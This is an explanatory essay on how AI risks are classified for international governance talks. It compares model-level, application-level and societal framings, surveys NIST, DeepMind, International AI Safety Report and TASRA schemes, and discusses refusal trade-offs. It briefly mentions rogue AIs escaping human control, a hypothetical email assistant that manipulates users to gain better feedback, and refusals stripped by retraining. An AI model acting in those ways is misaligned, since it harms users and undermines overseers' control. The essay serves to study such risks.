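# Dividing AI risks into model-level and societal categories for governance talks

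## What a risk category is and what governance talks use it for

AI risk classification means dividing the possible harms of artificial intelligence into a few named groups. Governments, standards bodies and researchers do this before they discuss AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements through which people try to steer the technology. Much of the current discussion concerns general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Concerns about these models include fabricated medical advice, help with biological weapons and fewer jobs for young writers. No meeting can cover the full range of concerns at once, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of them.

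No single way of dividing AI risks has prevailed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks (broad harm from widespread deployment). The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses five in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026): misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risk. Both documents address governments, and the list an official uses to plan a meeting will affect its agenda.

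### Risk source, harm and risk

A companion chatbot is a program that plays a character and offers its user friendship. If one tends to agree with whatever its user writes, it may agree with a user who wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine. That tendency is a risk source, the International Organization for Standardization's term for any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others (ISO, 2018). If the user stops the medicine and falls ill, the illness is the harm. In product safety, harm means damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with a person's fundamental rights (Leone de Castris, *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*).

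Risk is a measure that takes in both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, defines it in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* as a "combination" of two things, how probable it is that harm occurs and how severe that harm would be. The word "combination" leaves the arithmetic open. A common shortcut is to multiply:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

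Under this formula, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of some disaster counts as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance of something a hundredth as bad. Someone who thinks irreversible disasters deserve extra weight can accept the legal definition but refuse to multiply probability by severity. The definition also helps locate disagreements. Two delegations may agree that a model's knowledge of chemistry is a risk source, and agree on how terrible a chemical attack would be, but disagree widely about the size of the risk because they assign different probabilities to an attack.

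ISO defines risk more broadly, as the good or bad effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Leone de Castris contrasts this organisational approach with the AI Act's product-safety approach. For the company behind the companion chatbot, organisational risk includes lawsuits and lost subscribers, and an addictive product may appear low-risk by that measure for years. Talks between governments are mostly about harm to people, so the product-safety sense is the useful one there.

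### Model, system, application and society

The chatbot runs on a model, a computer program that learned from a large body of data how to turn an input, here text, into an output. A model-level risk is one that researchers trace to the trained model itself and study by testing or changing it. The habit of agreeing with the user is an example if it comes from training, because it would then appear in any chat interface that uses the model.

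Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. To turn a model into a companion chatbot, the builder might add a chat window, filters that block some content and a written description of the character.

An application is a system in a particular use by particular people. Application-level risks arise from how a company builds a model into a product or from who uses it. For example, a model could answer customers' questions about late parcels. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots, along with spam filters, among the uses that face few or no rules. The same model would pose different risks as a friend to a lonely teenager.

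*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a fourteen-year-old formed a relationship over several months with a character on Character.AI, a companion service. The relationship ended in his death by suicide. The contributing failures listed in the paper include the lack of any route to crisis help when a user showed signs of self-harm, and an emotionally intimate style that was available to a minor. Changes to the product could have addressed both failures without changing the model.

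A societal risk arises from the combined effect of many such uses on institutions, economies or public life. Companion apps now have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small share of those users show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. Detecting this requires studying large numbers of users over time, because neither testing a model nor inspecting one company's product would reveal it.

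### Boxes and the rule that fills them

A classification scheme has a set of categories and a rule for assigning risks to them. It is easy to publish the categories without the rule. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, collect older definitions, some of which stress the categories ("boxes" that do "some kind of work") and others the rule ("decision rules"). They surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and concluded that people in their own field, information systems, had mostly developed them ad hoc.

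The Character.AI case shows why the rule matters. Jiao and colleagues classify it by harm as a loss of life, under physical and health harms, and by what failed as overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design, which invites people to treat software as a person. Neither classification is wrong. Nickerson and colleagues adopt the view that a taxonomy, unlike a description of the world, is neither true nor false. It can still be judged by how well it serves a given purpose, and there are four usual tests for this.

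### Four tests

Risk categories should not overlap, and together they should cover every risk. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* formally defines categories as mutually exclusive if no object can have more than one characteristic in a dimension, and collectively exhaustive if every object must have one. The World Internet Conference's five groups overlap because "misuse" names a cause of harm and "information integrity" names something that is harmed. For example, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to pose as a lonely person's new friend commits a crime and also damages the integrity of information, so the case belongs in two groups.

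The standard solution is to classify risks along several dimensions instead of in one list. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue that does this, the AI Risk Repository. One of its two classifications records who or what caused a harm, whether on purpose, and when. The other records the domain, such as misinformation or privacy. The fraudster then gets an entry in each, so nobody has to choose between the two.

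Coverage is harder to judge, because people notice a gap only when someone raises a risk that fits no category. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares ten established classifications with a new list of 15 categories of risk from workplace AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The older schemes covered effects on how society functions well, but they were not designed for the organisational and operational problems that agents cause in the workplace. A scheme can cover every risk by adding an "other" category, but this doesn't make it more useful.

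Would two people file the same risk alike? This can be measured. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children, and before settling their differences they checked how well two coders agreed on a random sample of 150. They used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree fully and 0 when they do no better than chance. It was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it, so on the latter the coders still had a third of the disagreement that chance would produce. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80 and treat results from 0.67 to 0.80 as tentative. The border between improper and malicious use was one of those on which the coders agreed least. This is worrying because intent also separates malicious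 use from malfunction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There is little reason to expect delegations from rival states, which have no shared codebook, to do better than these coders, who belonged to one team and used the same one.

The last test of a risk category is whether it helps someone act. If a regulator files the Character.AI case under loss of life, the file records how serious the harm was but not who should act on it. If the regulator files it under design, the file identifies the company that runs the product. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a conversation can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a filter that checks messages one at a time cannot catch it. The company has to evaluate whole sessions, give guardians some view of them and pass emergencies on to people. In another of their cases, an AI weapons detector at a school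 near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In that case the school was the one with control, and it had no human check before the police response.

These tests can conflict. In the figures from Jiao and colleagues, the codes for what failed are more useful for finding a remedy, but the coders agreed on them less.

### Three kinds of talks

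Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, participants represent their governments. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, define Track II as non-governmental, informal contact between private citizens. The two can run at the same time. American and Chinese envoys held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva while experts from both countries, many with close government ties, met in Thailand (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). Track 1.5 talks include both officials and people outside government. At one in Beijing in August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

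Governments care what private citizens say to each other partly because they can disown it. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can try out ideas there while governments keep "total deniability". Organisers often protect the speakers too. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, suggests in *International AI safety dialogues* using the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

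Guest and Williams worry that people who speak this freely may reveal how to build more powerful systems, or how far their own country has got. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements to steer a model. It makes a model both safer and more useful, so an expert who explains it to a rival helps the rival improve both safety and usefulness. Guest and Williams therefore choose topics that people can discuss without revealing much, and they consider lessons from risk assessments and outside audits fairly safe to discuss.

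### What categories do in the room

The most obvious use of a risk category is to set the agenda for talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the official dialogue that the two presidents agreed on in May 2026 to begin with a short list of model risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could wreck critical infrastructure.

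The agenda then determines who should attend, and a meeting can fail if the two sides send people with different expertise. In Geneva in 2024, by one account, American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. The choice of participants can also shape the agenda. According to an article in China-US Focus, most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals, which can narrow the subject to national security before anyone has chosen a risk category.

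Policymakers also use risk categories to assign responsibility. For example, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on the provider of any general-purpose model classified as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

Finally, categories keep subjects out of a discussion. The World Internet Conference, for example, calls military AI an important part of safety governance but leaves it outside the scope of its report. MacCarthy and Schonander openly exclude export controls on chips, reasoning that a narrow technical exchange can go on while the two governments argue about trade. Anyone who thinks the excluded subject is the dangerous one must raise it elsewhere.

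### Three sorting rules

Most of the schemes that reach these talks sort risks by level (model, application or society), by cause (who or what caused the harm), by the area of life affected (such as health, work or elections), or by a mixture of these. The Character.AI case is an application-level risk, and the area of life it affects is health, or children. It is harder to classify by cause. Nobody meant to harm the boy, which rules out misuse, but the product may well have worked as its makers designed it, so "malfunction" doesn't quite fit either.

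## Where the line between model and society is drawn

People who call a risk "model-level" may mean any of four things: its cause lies in the model, the harm appears in the model's output, evaluators can measure it by testing the model, or the developer can fix it. A risk can fit one of these meanings and not another, so two delegations that agree to spend a day on model-level risks may arrive with different lists.

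### Four meanings of "model-level"

A risk passes the cause test if it comes from a fault in the trained model, so that the same fault would appear in any product built on that model. The test requires a fault because every AI risk would be model-level if a contribution from the model were enough. For example, a model's skill at writing advertisements contributes to copywriters losing their jobs, but that skill is not a fault.

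A risk passes the output test if an expert who knew nothing about the user or the purpose could recognise the harm in a single output. Sexual images of children pass, because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. An email asking a colleague to open an attachment fails, even when the attachment is a virus.

The measurement test requires that testers can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is from the model alone. The EU's AI Act uses a weaker version, which measures what a model can do and treats that as a proxy for the harm. Under Article 51, quoted in Apollo Research (2024), a general-purpose model can count as having what the Act calls "systemic risk" by having "high impact capabilities". Evaluators establish these with technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Apollo, which tests models, objected that nobody had yet specified the capabilities,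 so evaluators had to guess which tests to run.

A risk passes the remedy test if the developer can greatly reduce it by changing the model, without giving up most of the model's legitimate uses. Without the last condition, every risk would pass, because a developer can always delete the model.

### Four cases

| Case | Cause: is there a fault in the model? | Output: does one output show the harm? | Measurement: can tests of the model alone gauge the risk? | Remedy: can changes to the model greatly reduce it? |
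|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Yes | Yes, to a doctor | Partly: the error rate, but not who acts on the errors | Yes, though some errors remain |
| Voice-clone fraud | No | No | Partly: how convincing the voice is, but not how many frauds follow | Only at a high cost to honest users |
| Biased hiring | Sometimes | No, only a pattern across many outputs | Partly: some biases, but not their effect at a given employer | Partly |
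| Job losses | No | No | No: only which tasks the model can do | No |

Wrong medical advice comes closest to a pure model-level risk. Language models produce text by predicting the next word, and a likely sentence can be false. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls confident falsehoods "confabulations" in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), and describes them as a natural result of the models' design. In a draft three months earlier, NIST had called them "not an inherent flaw of language models themselves" and attributed them to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict words. That distinction is hard to follow, because pre-training produces the model, and the final version drops it.

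The difficulty with medical advice lies in measurement. Testers can count how often a model's answers are wrong, but the risk to patients depends on more than that:

probability of harm = P(wrong answer) × P(someone acts on it) × P(injury if they do)

Tests of the model measure only the first factor. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, or 20 in every 1,000. In a hospital where nurses catch 19 of those 20, one reaches a patient. If the same patients use the chatbot at home, where nobody checks its answers, all 20 reach them, even though the model and its test score are the same.

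In voice-clone fraud, a criminal imitates a daughter's voice and asks her father for money. The model does what an honest customer would want, so the model isn't at fault. The recording alone doesn't reveal the harm either, because the daughter might have agreed to the cloning. The developer could remove the cloning ability, but then people who have lost their speech could not get their own voices back. A better remedy would be for the product to check that the speaker has consented.

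Experts disagree about how to classify biased hiring. NIST suggests treating harmful bias as a technical or model risk, which fits a classification by cause. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, classifies bias by where the discrimination takes effect. It places bias in an outer layer, among the harms that appear when users and institutions use models, while acknowledging that the causes may lie in the training data or the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). China's official division into inherent and application risks raises the same choice between classifying bias by its cause and by where it takes effect.

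Bias shows only when someone compares many applications, because one rejection looks much like another. Risk also depends on what the model is used for, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, said in comments to NIST (CDT, 2024). A system built to scan CVs may pose a high risk of discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm. For a general model with no specified use, both risks may be unknown, because the assessor can't see how later developers will adapt it.

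Job losses fail all four tests. Copywriters' jobs are at greater risk when a model writes better advertisements, so the risk involves no fault in the model and no harmful output. Evaluations can show which tasks a model can do, but employers decide whom to dismiss. A developer could protect copywriters only by making the model worse at writing.

### NIST's three levels

NIST AI 600-1 is a voluntary guide for organisations. It describes risks along several dimensions, of which level, or "scope" in NIST's vocabulary, is one. The others are the stage in a system's life at which a risk arises, its source and how quickly it unfolds. Scope has three levels:

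- the individual model or system;
- the application or implementation, meaning a specific use case;
- the ecosystem, meaning anything beyond a single system or organisation.

NIST's examples of the ecosystem level include effects on labour markets and "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. NIST's lowest level combines the model and the system, which the AI Act separates. An American and a European official could therefore disagree about whether a faulty content filter is a model-level problem, even if they agree on what is wrong with it.

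In the draft, NIST asked the public whether to sort its 12 risks further into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. In the final version, NIST offers this grouping only in a footnote, as one possible approach, and warns that some risks cut across the groups. Data privacy appears in all three. "Human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance and emotional entanglement with a chatbot, appears under misuse, although a lonely teenager who grows attached to a companion app isn't misusing it. This placement may be left over from the draft, where the definition of that risk also included abuse and misuse by humans. The final definition doesn't include them. None of the 12 definitions mentions jobs, although labour markets are one of NIST's examples of the ecosystem level.

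NIST has fewer testing methods for the higher levels. Models and systems can be tested by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. Applications can be tested in the field, with users and under conditions like those of their eventual use. NIST's ARIA programme, which began in May 2024, follows the same order, with levels that the AI Alliance quotes as model testing, red-teaming and field testing. None of the three would detect a change in the labour market, and NIST concedes that gaps in current measurement make ecosystem-level effects hard to estimate. It also criticises some tests at the lowest level, since passing a professional licensing exam written for humans does not show that a model is reliable in that profession.

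### Layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind, proposed a scheme that looks similar but distinguishes its three layers by what the tester examines.

| Layer | What testers examine | Methods | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts in isolation, including training data and outputs | Benchmarks, human ratings of outputs, adversarial testing | Model developers |
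| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system, and for whom it works | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Application developers |
| Systemic impact | Effects on society, the economy and the natural environment | Pilots and staged releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments and other third parties |

The capability, human interaction and systemic layers are layers of testing, and a single risk can appear in all three. Misinformation is the worked example. At the capability layer, testers count a system's factual errors. At the human interaction layer, experimenters find out whether people believe those errors, which may depend on whether the product labels synthetic content. At the systemic layer, researchers study whether trust in shared media declines, which depends partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and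 other institutions that people rely on. Classifying misinformation as either a "capability risk" or a "systemic risk" would therefore misuse the scheme.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers once judged a system's safety by examining each part for possible failures and adding up the results. That worked for closed industrial processes, but it doesn't work for systems in which software and people interact freely, because their interactions can cause accidents even when every part works.

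Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety tests that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most examined capability, and tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three quarters covered only text. Four covered audio and none covered video, which left few ways to measure the risk of voice cloning. Coverage was incomplete even in areas with many tests. Of 83 tests for the misrepresentation of social groups, 60 covered only text, and many of the tests for discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour. The survey is three years old and its counts are surely out of date, but it still shows why the measurement test is a poor guide to what matters. An agenda based on the tests available in 2023 would have left out most of what happens to users.

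Weidinger and colleagues use Collingridge's dilemma to describe the trade-off between testing early and testing late. Tests early in development can still inform changes to the technology but give an inaccurate picture of its effects, while tests after release are more accurate, but by then the technology is harder to change.

The division of responsibility deserves some suspicion because a model developer proposed it, and it gives model developers the main responsibility for the layer they already test. The paper adds, however, that responsibilities overlap and that developers often build the product too. Part of the division also has support from outside the industry. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, recommends that companies deploying AI assess the risks of their own use cases rather than systemic risks. It also recommends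 involving outside experts in the companies' decisions, on the grounds that firms lack the independence to judge dangers to the public on their own.

### The objection that safety is not in the model

Many companies and regulators assume that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in March 2024, rejects the assumption. It deals mainly with misuse, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

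1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, where and for what.
2. The model has no access to much of that context, and a person who means harm can withhold it.
3. Most requests that serve a harmful purpose look the same as requests that serve a harmless one.
4. So a developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests will miss many of them, block many harmless ones, or both.
5. So defences against misuse must lie mostly outside the model.

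Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant viruses. A phishing email may simply tell someone that a project is due and ask them to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. To rule out phishing emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails.

Similarly, even if a model never produced a false sentence, a propagandist could use it for disinformation by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

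They want defences at the places where attackers use the outputs. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work no matter who or what wrote the message. They also want companies to monitor the accounts that use their models, because it is much easier to judge an account from hundreds of queries than from one. A developer can respond to misuse by suspending an account, without changing the model. The claim that a developer can fix a problem is therefore broader than the claim that the developer can fix it in the model, but people who defend model-level rules often treat the two claims as the same.

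Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text are problems whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models not to produce them. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, since doing so sacrifices far less than blocking all emails. Their argument does not cover over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and they agree that studying models makes sense for that harm.

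### Acting once for all later uses

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because O'Keefe's claim is about remedies, while Narayanan and Kapoor's first three premises are about causes and what a model can detect. Someone could accept all three premises and still think that changing the model is sometimes the best remedy.

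The main argument for this view is that a developer can act once for all later uses. Thousands of products may run on one model. If its developer removes a dangerous ability before release, none of those products starts out with it, and regulators don't have to find and persuade thousands of builders. The Knight essay reports this as the supporters' case, along with the argument that some outputs are harmful in themselves and are easiest to prevent during development. The essay itself mostly sides with the critics.

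A rough calculation shows when such a measure is worthwhile, even if the model cannot tell honest users from dishonest ones. Let *p* be the share of malicious requests among all requests of a certain kind, *H* the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *B* the benefit lost when the model refuses an honest one. Refusing every request of that kind does more good than harm if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

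Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious. Refusal is then justified only if the harm prevented by refusing a malicious request is about 10,000 times the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Requests for ordinary emails fall far short of that ratio. A request for a step that hardly anyone needs except to build a weapon might easily exceed it, because the request is more likely to be malicious and the potential harm is enormous. AI help with biological weapons is the usual example. So a refusal built into the model can still be the right policy even if premises 1 to 3 are all true.

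*H* has to count only the harm that a refusal prevents. If the attacker can get the same help from a search engine or another model, *H* is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call the added danger marginal risk and want people to assess it separately for each kind of misuse. They report that a joint study found the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent. That was in early 2024, and the judgement about software flaws would need redoing now.

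Fixing one component and assuming the harm is gone is also dangerous. The Knight essay compares this with the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system because the levee had failed, but run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay's AI example is long conversations, which can weaken the effect of a model's safety training in ways its developers did not anticipate.

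### Capability added after training

The argument for acting once assumes that the developer knows, before release, what the model will be able to do. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) question that assumption. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They use "model-level governance" for measures based on a model's capability profile, such as tests for dangerous abilities before release. Such measures rest on the assumption that capability depends mainly on the computing power and data used in training. The paper is about "non-model gains", which are improvements in capability from other sources.

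One source is computing power at the time of use, which lets a model work longer on a question or try many answers. With one such technique, the small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

Builders can also add software around the model, such as tools or a scaffold, which is a program that organises the model's work into steps or coordinates several copies of it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such system to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. A scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and once its design is public anyone can copy it. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold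 around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The remaining source of gains is restricted assets the developer doesn't have, such as classified data on weapons or software flaws known only to a government. Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody outside can measure these gains well. They cite a study in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

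One problem for rules aimed at models is that a test before release shows only the minimum that people can later get out of a model. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could extract in a given time, and repeating the tests after release as new techniques appear. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute have a related problem, since a smaller model with a good scaffold may fall below the threshold and be just as dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called the common threshold of 10^26 operations rather arbitrary.

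The second consequence is that other parties need duties too. If a company builds a coding agent that is much more capable than the model inside it, the company is best placed to test the agent. The paper also discusses rules for whole organisations, for how AI agents act and interact, and for cloud providers, which might notice unusual surges in computing. It acknowledges that rules for organisations can turn into box-ticking and do little about models that anyone can download, and that cloud monitoring may prove unworkable for legal and commercial reasons.

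Critics can reply that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, since most of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this. They want to add to model-level rules, not replace them, and they answer that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the best results still need the best models. That answer seems right, but it also means the case for acting early on the most capable models stands.

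Gains from outside the model weaken the measurement test more than the remedy test. A test result goes out of date when someone builds a better scaffold, but a refusal the developer trained into the model still works inside the new scaffold, at least while the developer hosts the model and nobody finds a way around the refusal. Users can remove the refusal from a downloadable model by retraining it.

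### Which premises survive

The premise that harm depends on context has held up well. In its general framework, NIST likewise treats the acceptable level of risk as specific to the application and use case. Even specialists in catastrophic risk have moved away from looking at the model alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It discusses AI systems, including their tools, scaffolding and interfaces, because most efforts to model these risks would assess the whole system.

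The premise that the model lacks the context is weaker than it was in 2024, when a typical user asked a chatbot for one email. An agent that gathers details about the victim, writes the email and builds the fake web page has access to most of the evidence. Attackers can still keep the context from any one model by dividing the work among several accounts or models, but this now requires extra effort.

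Harmful and harmless requests look alike when they are for emails, summaries or most computer code, but not when they are for the few outputs that are harmful in themselves. The resemblance also matters less for requests that honest people seldom make. Most of the defence against misuse through ordinary outputs therefore has to be outside the model. This doesn't apply to wrong medical advice, which developers can and should reduce in the model. If only model developers attended a meeting on voice-clone fraud, it would lack the banks, which can hold a suspicious payment before the money leaves the victim's account.

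## Sorting by cause: misuse, malfunction and structural risk

Voice-clone fraud is hard to classify by level, because the model, the app and the bank are all involved, but easier to classify by cause, because a criminal set out to rob someone. Schemes that sort by cause classify a harm by how it comes about, and in particular by whether anyone intended it. By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse, in which people use AI to do wrong, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report* calls these accidents malfunctions. Copywriters' job losses to AI fit neither category, because the model is working properly and the company that buys it is not committing a crime.

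### Adding structure to misuse and accidents

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who use only these two categories tend to look at the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They then choose policies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted analysts to add what they called a structural perspective, which asks how AI changes the situation in which people compete and how competition changes what people do with AI.

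One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI might make it much easier to track an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. A country that feared losing its missiles would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made war more likely without anyone misusing it or any AI system failing, and the war itself might not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

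Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate misuse and malfunction from structural risk by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A fraud doesn't happen if the fraudster has no access to the tool, and a more careful engineer may prevent a crash. A risk is structural to the extent that changing one person's behaviour leaves it about as large as before. For example, replacing a nervous general with a calm one doesn't remove the incentive to fire first. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

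They offered structure as a perspective on all risks, including those that look like plain misuse or accidents, but many later writers treat it as a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that builds on their work, says one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague and it would overlap with the other two. If a meeting covers structural risk in a separate session, participants may spend the other sessions discussing fraud and faulty systems without asking what pressures produced them.

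The older pair is still in use. When a United Nations scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report in July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophic harm by AI "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, blamed "the forces driving AI forward", which is closer to a structural explanation.

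### Critch and Russell's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) covers only harm to society at large and sorts it by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. To make its classification exhaustive, it borrows a method from safety engineering, a tree of yes-or-no questions meant to place every possible failure on some branch. The user starts with the first question and moves to the next after each "yes". The first "no" determines the risk type, and answering "yes" to every question gives the sixth type.

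| Question | Answer | Risk type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and took over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | Half of all people in their twenties adopt a free advice chatbot, and whole groups of friends quit their jobs on its advice |
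| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that it gets better feedback when it makes users nervous about offending each other |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | No | 4. Wilful indifference | A company ignores its own staff's worries about a profitable system that wins users by causing them problems |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Someone converts software for delivery drones to carry explosives |
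| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Yes | 6. State weaponisation | Armed drones kill people on a large scale in a war |

Only the flash crash really happened. *TASRA* presents the others as stories or possibilities.

The tree is designed to give every harm to society exactly one type, so it passes two of the usual tests for a classification scheme. Critch and Russell point out that this alone proves little, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would pass the same tests and be useless. They chose to sort by accountability because it can help people find new risks and policies that might work.

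The tree also separates harms that might all be called accidents. Types 2, 3 and 4 are all unintended, but in type 4 the creators foresaw the harm. The drawback is that anyone classifying a harm needs to know what the creators expected, and a company has strong reasons to keep that private.

A more serious problem is that the questions are about a technology's creators, although customers commit much of the misuse. Suppose a firm sells voice cloning to people who have lost their speech, expects some fraud and takes precautions against it. The firm is a unified group, expects a large impact and a substantial risk, and intends no harm. The tree therefore classifies the fraud as wilful indifference, which is unfair to the firm and leaves out the fraudster. The drone example shows that Critch and Russell meant to include people who convert someone else's technology, but the questions cover those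 people only if they count as its creators.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four causes of catastrophe: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). In an AI race, competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents like the one that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle, and they include leaks of dangerous models. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control because of the goals the systems have acquired. The list thus separates harm caused by a badly run laboratory from harm caused by a model's own behaviour, both of which could be called accidents.

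### The mandate of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has far more official backing than these academic schemes. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared body of evidence on advanced AI. Bengio chairs the report, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on it. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The writers decide on the content themselves and recommend no policies.

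The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as frontier risks, while also recognising wider concerns such as fairness and human rights. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves these out, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN panel. It therefore does not cover biased hiring, whatever causes the bias. Officials who copy the three headings into an agenda will leave out the same risks, perhaps without noticing.

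The three categories have these definitions:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm.
- **Malfunction:** a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and the result is a harmful or incorrect output or a disruption.
- **Systemic risk:** harm results from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, as with effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

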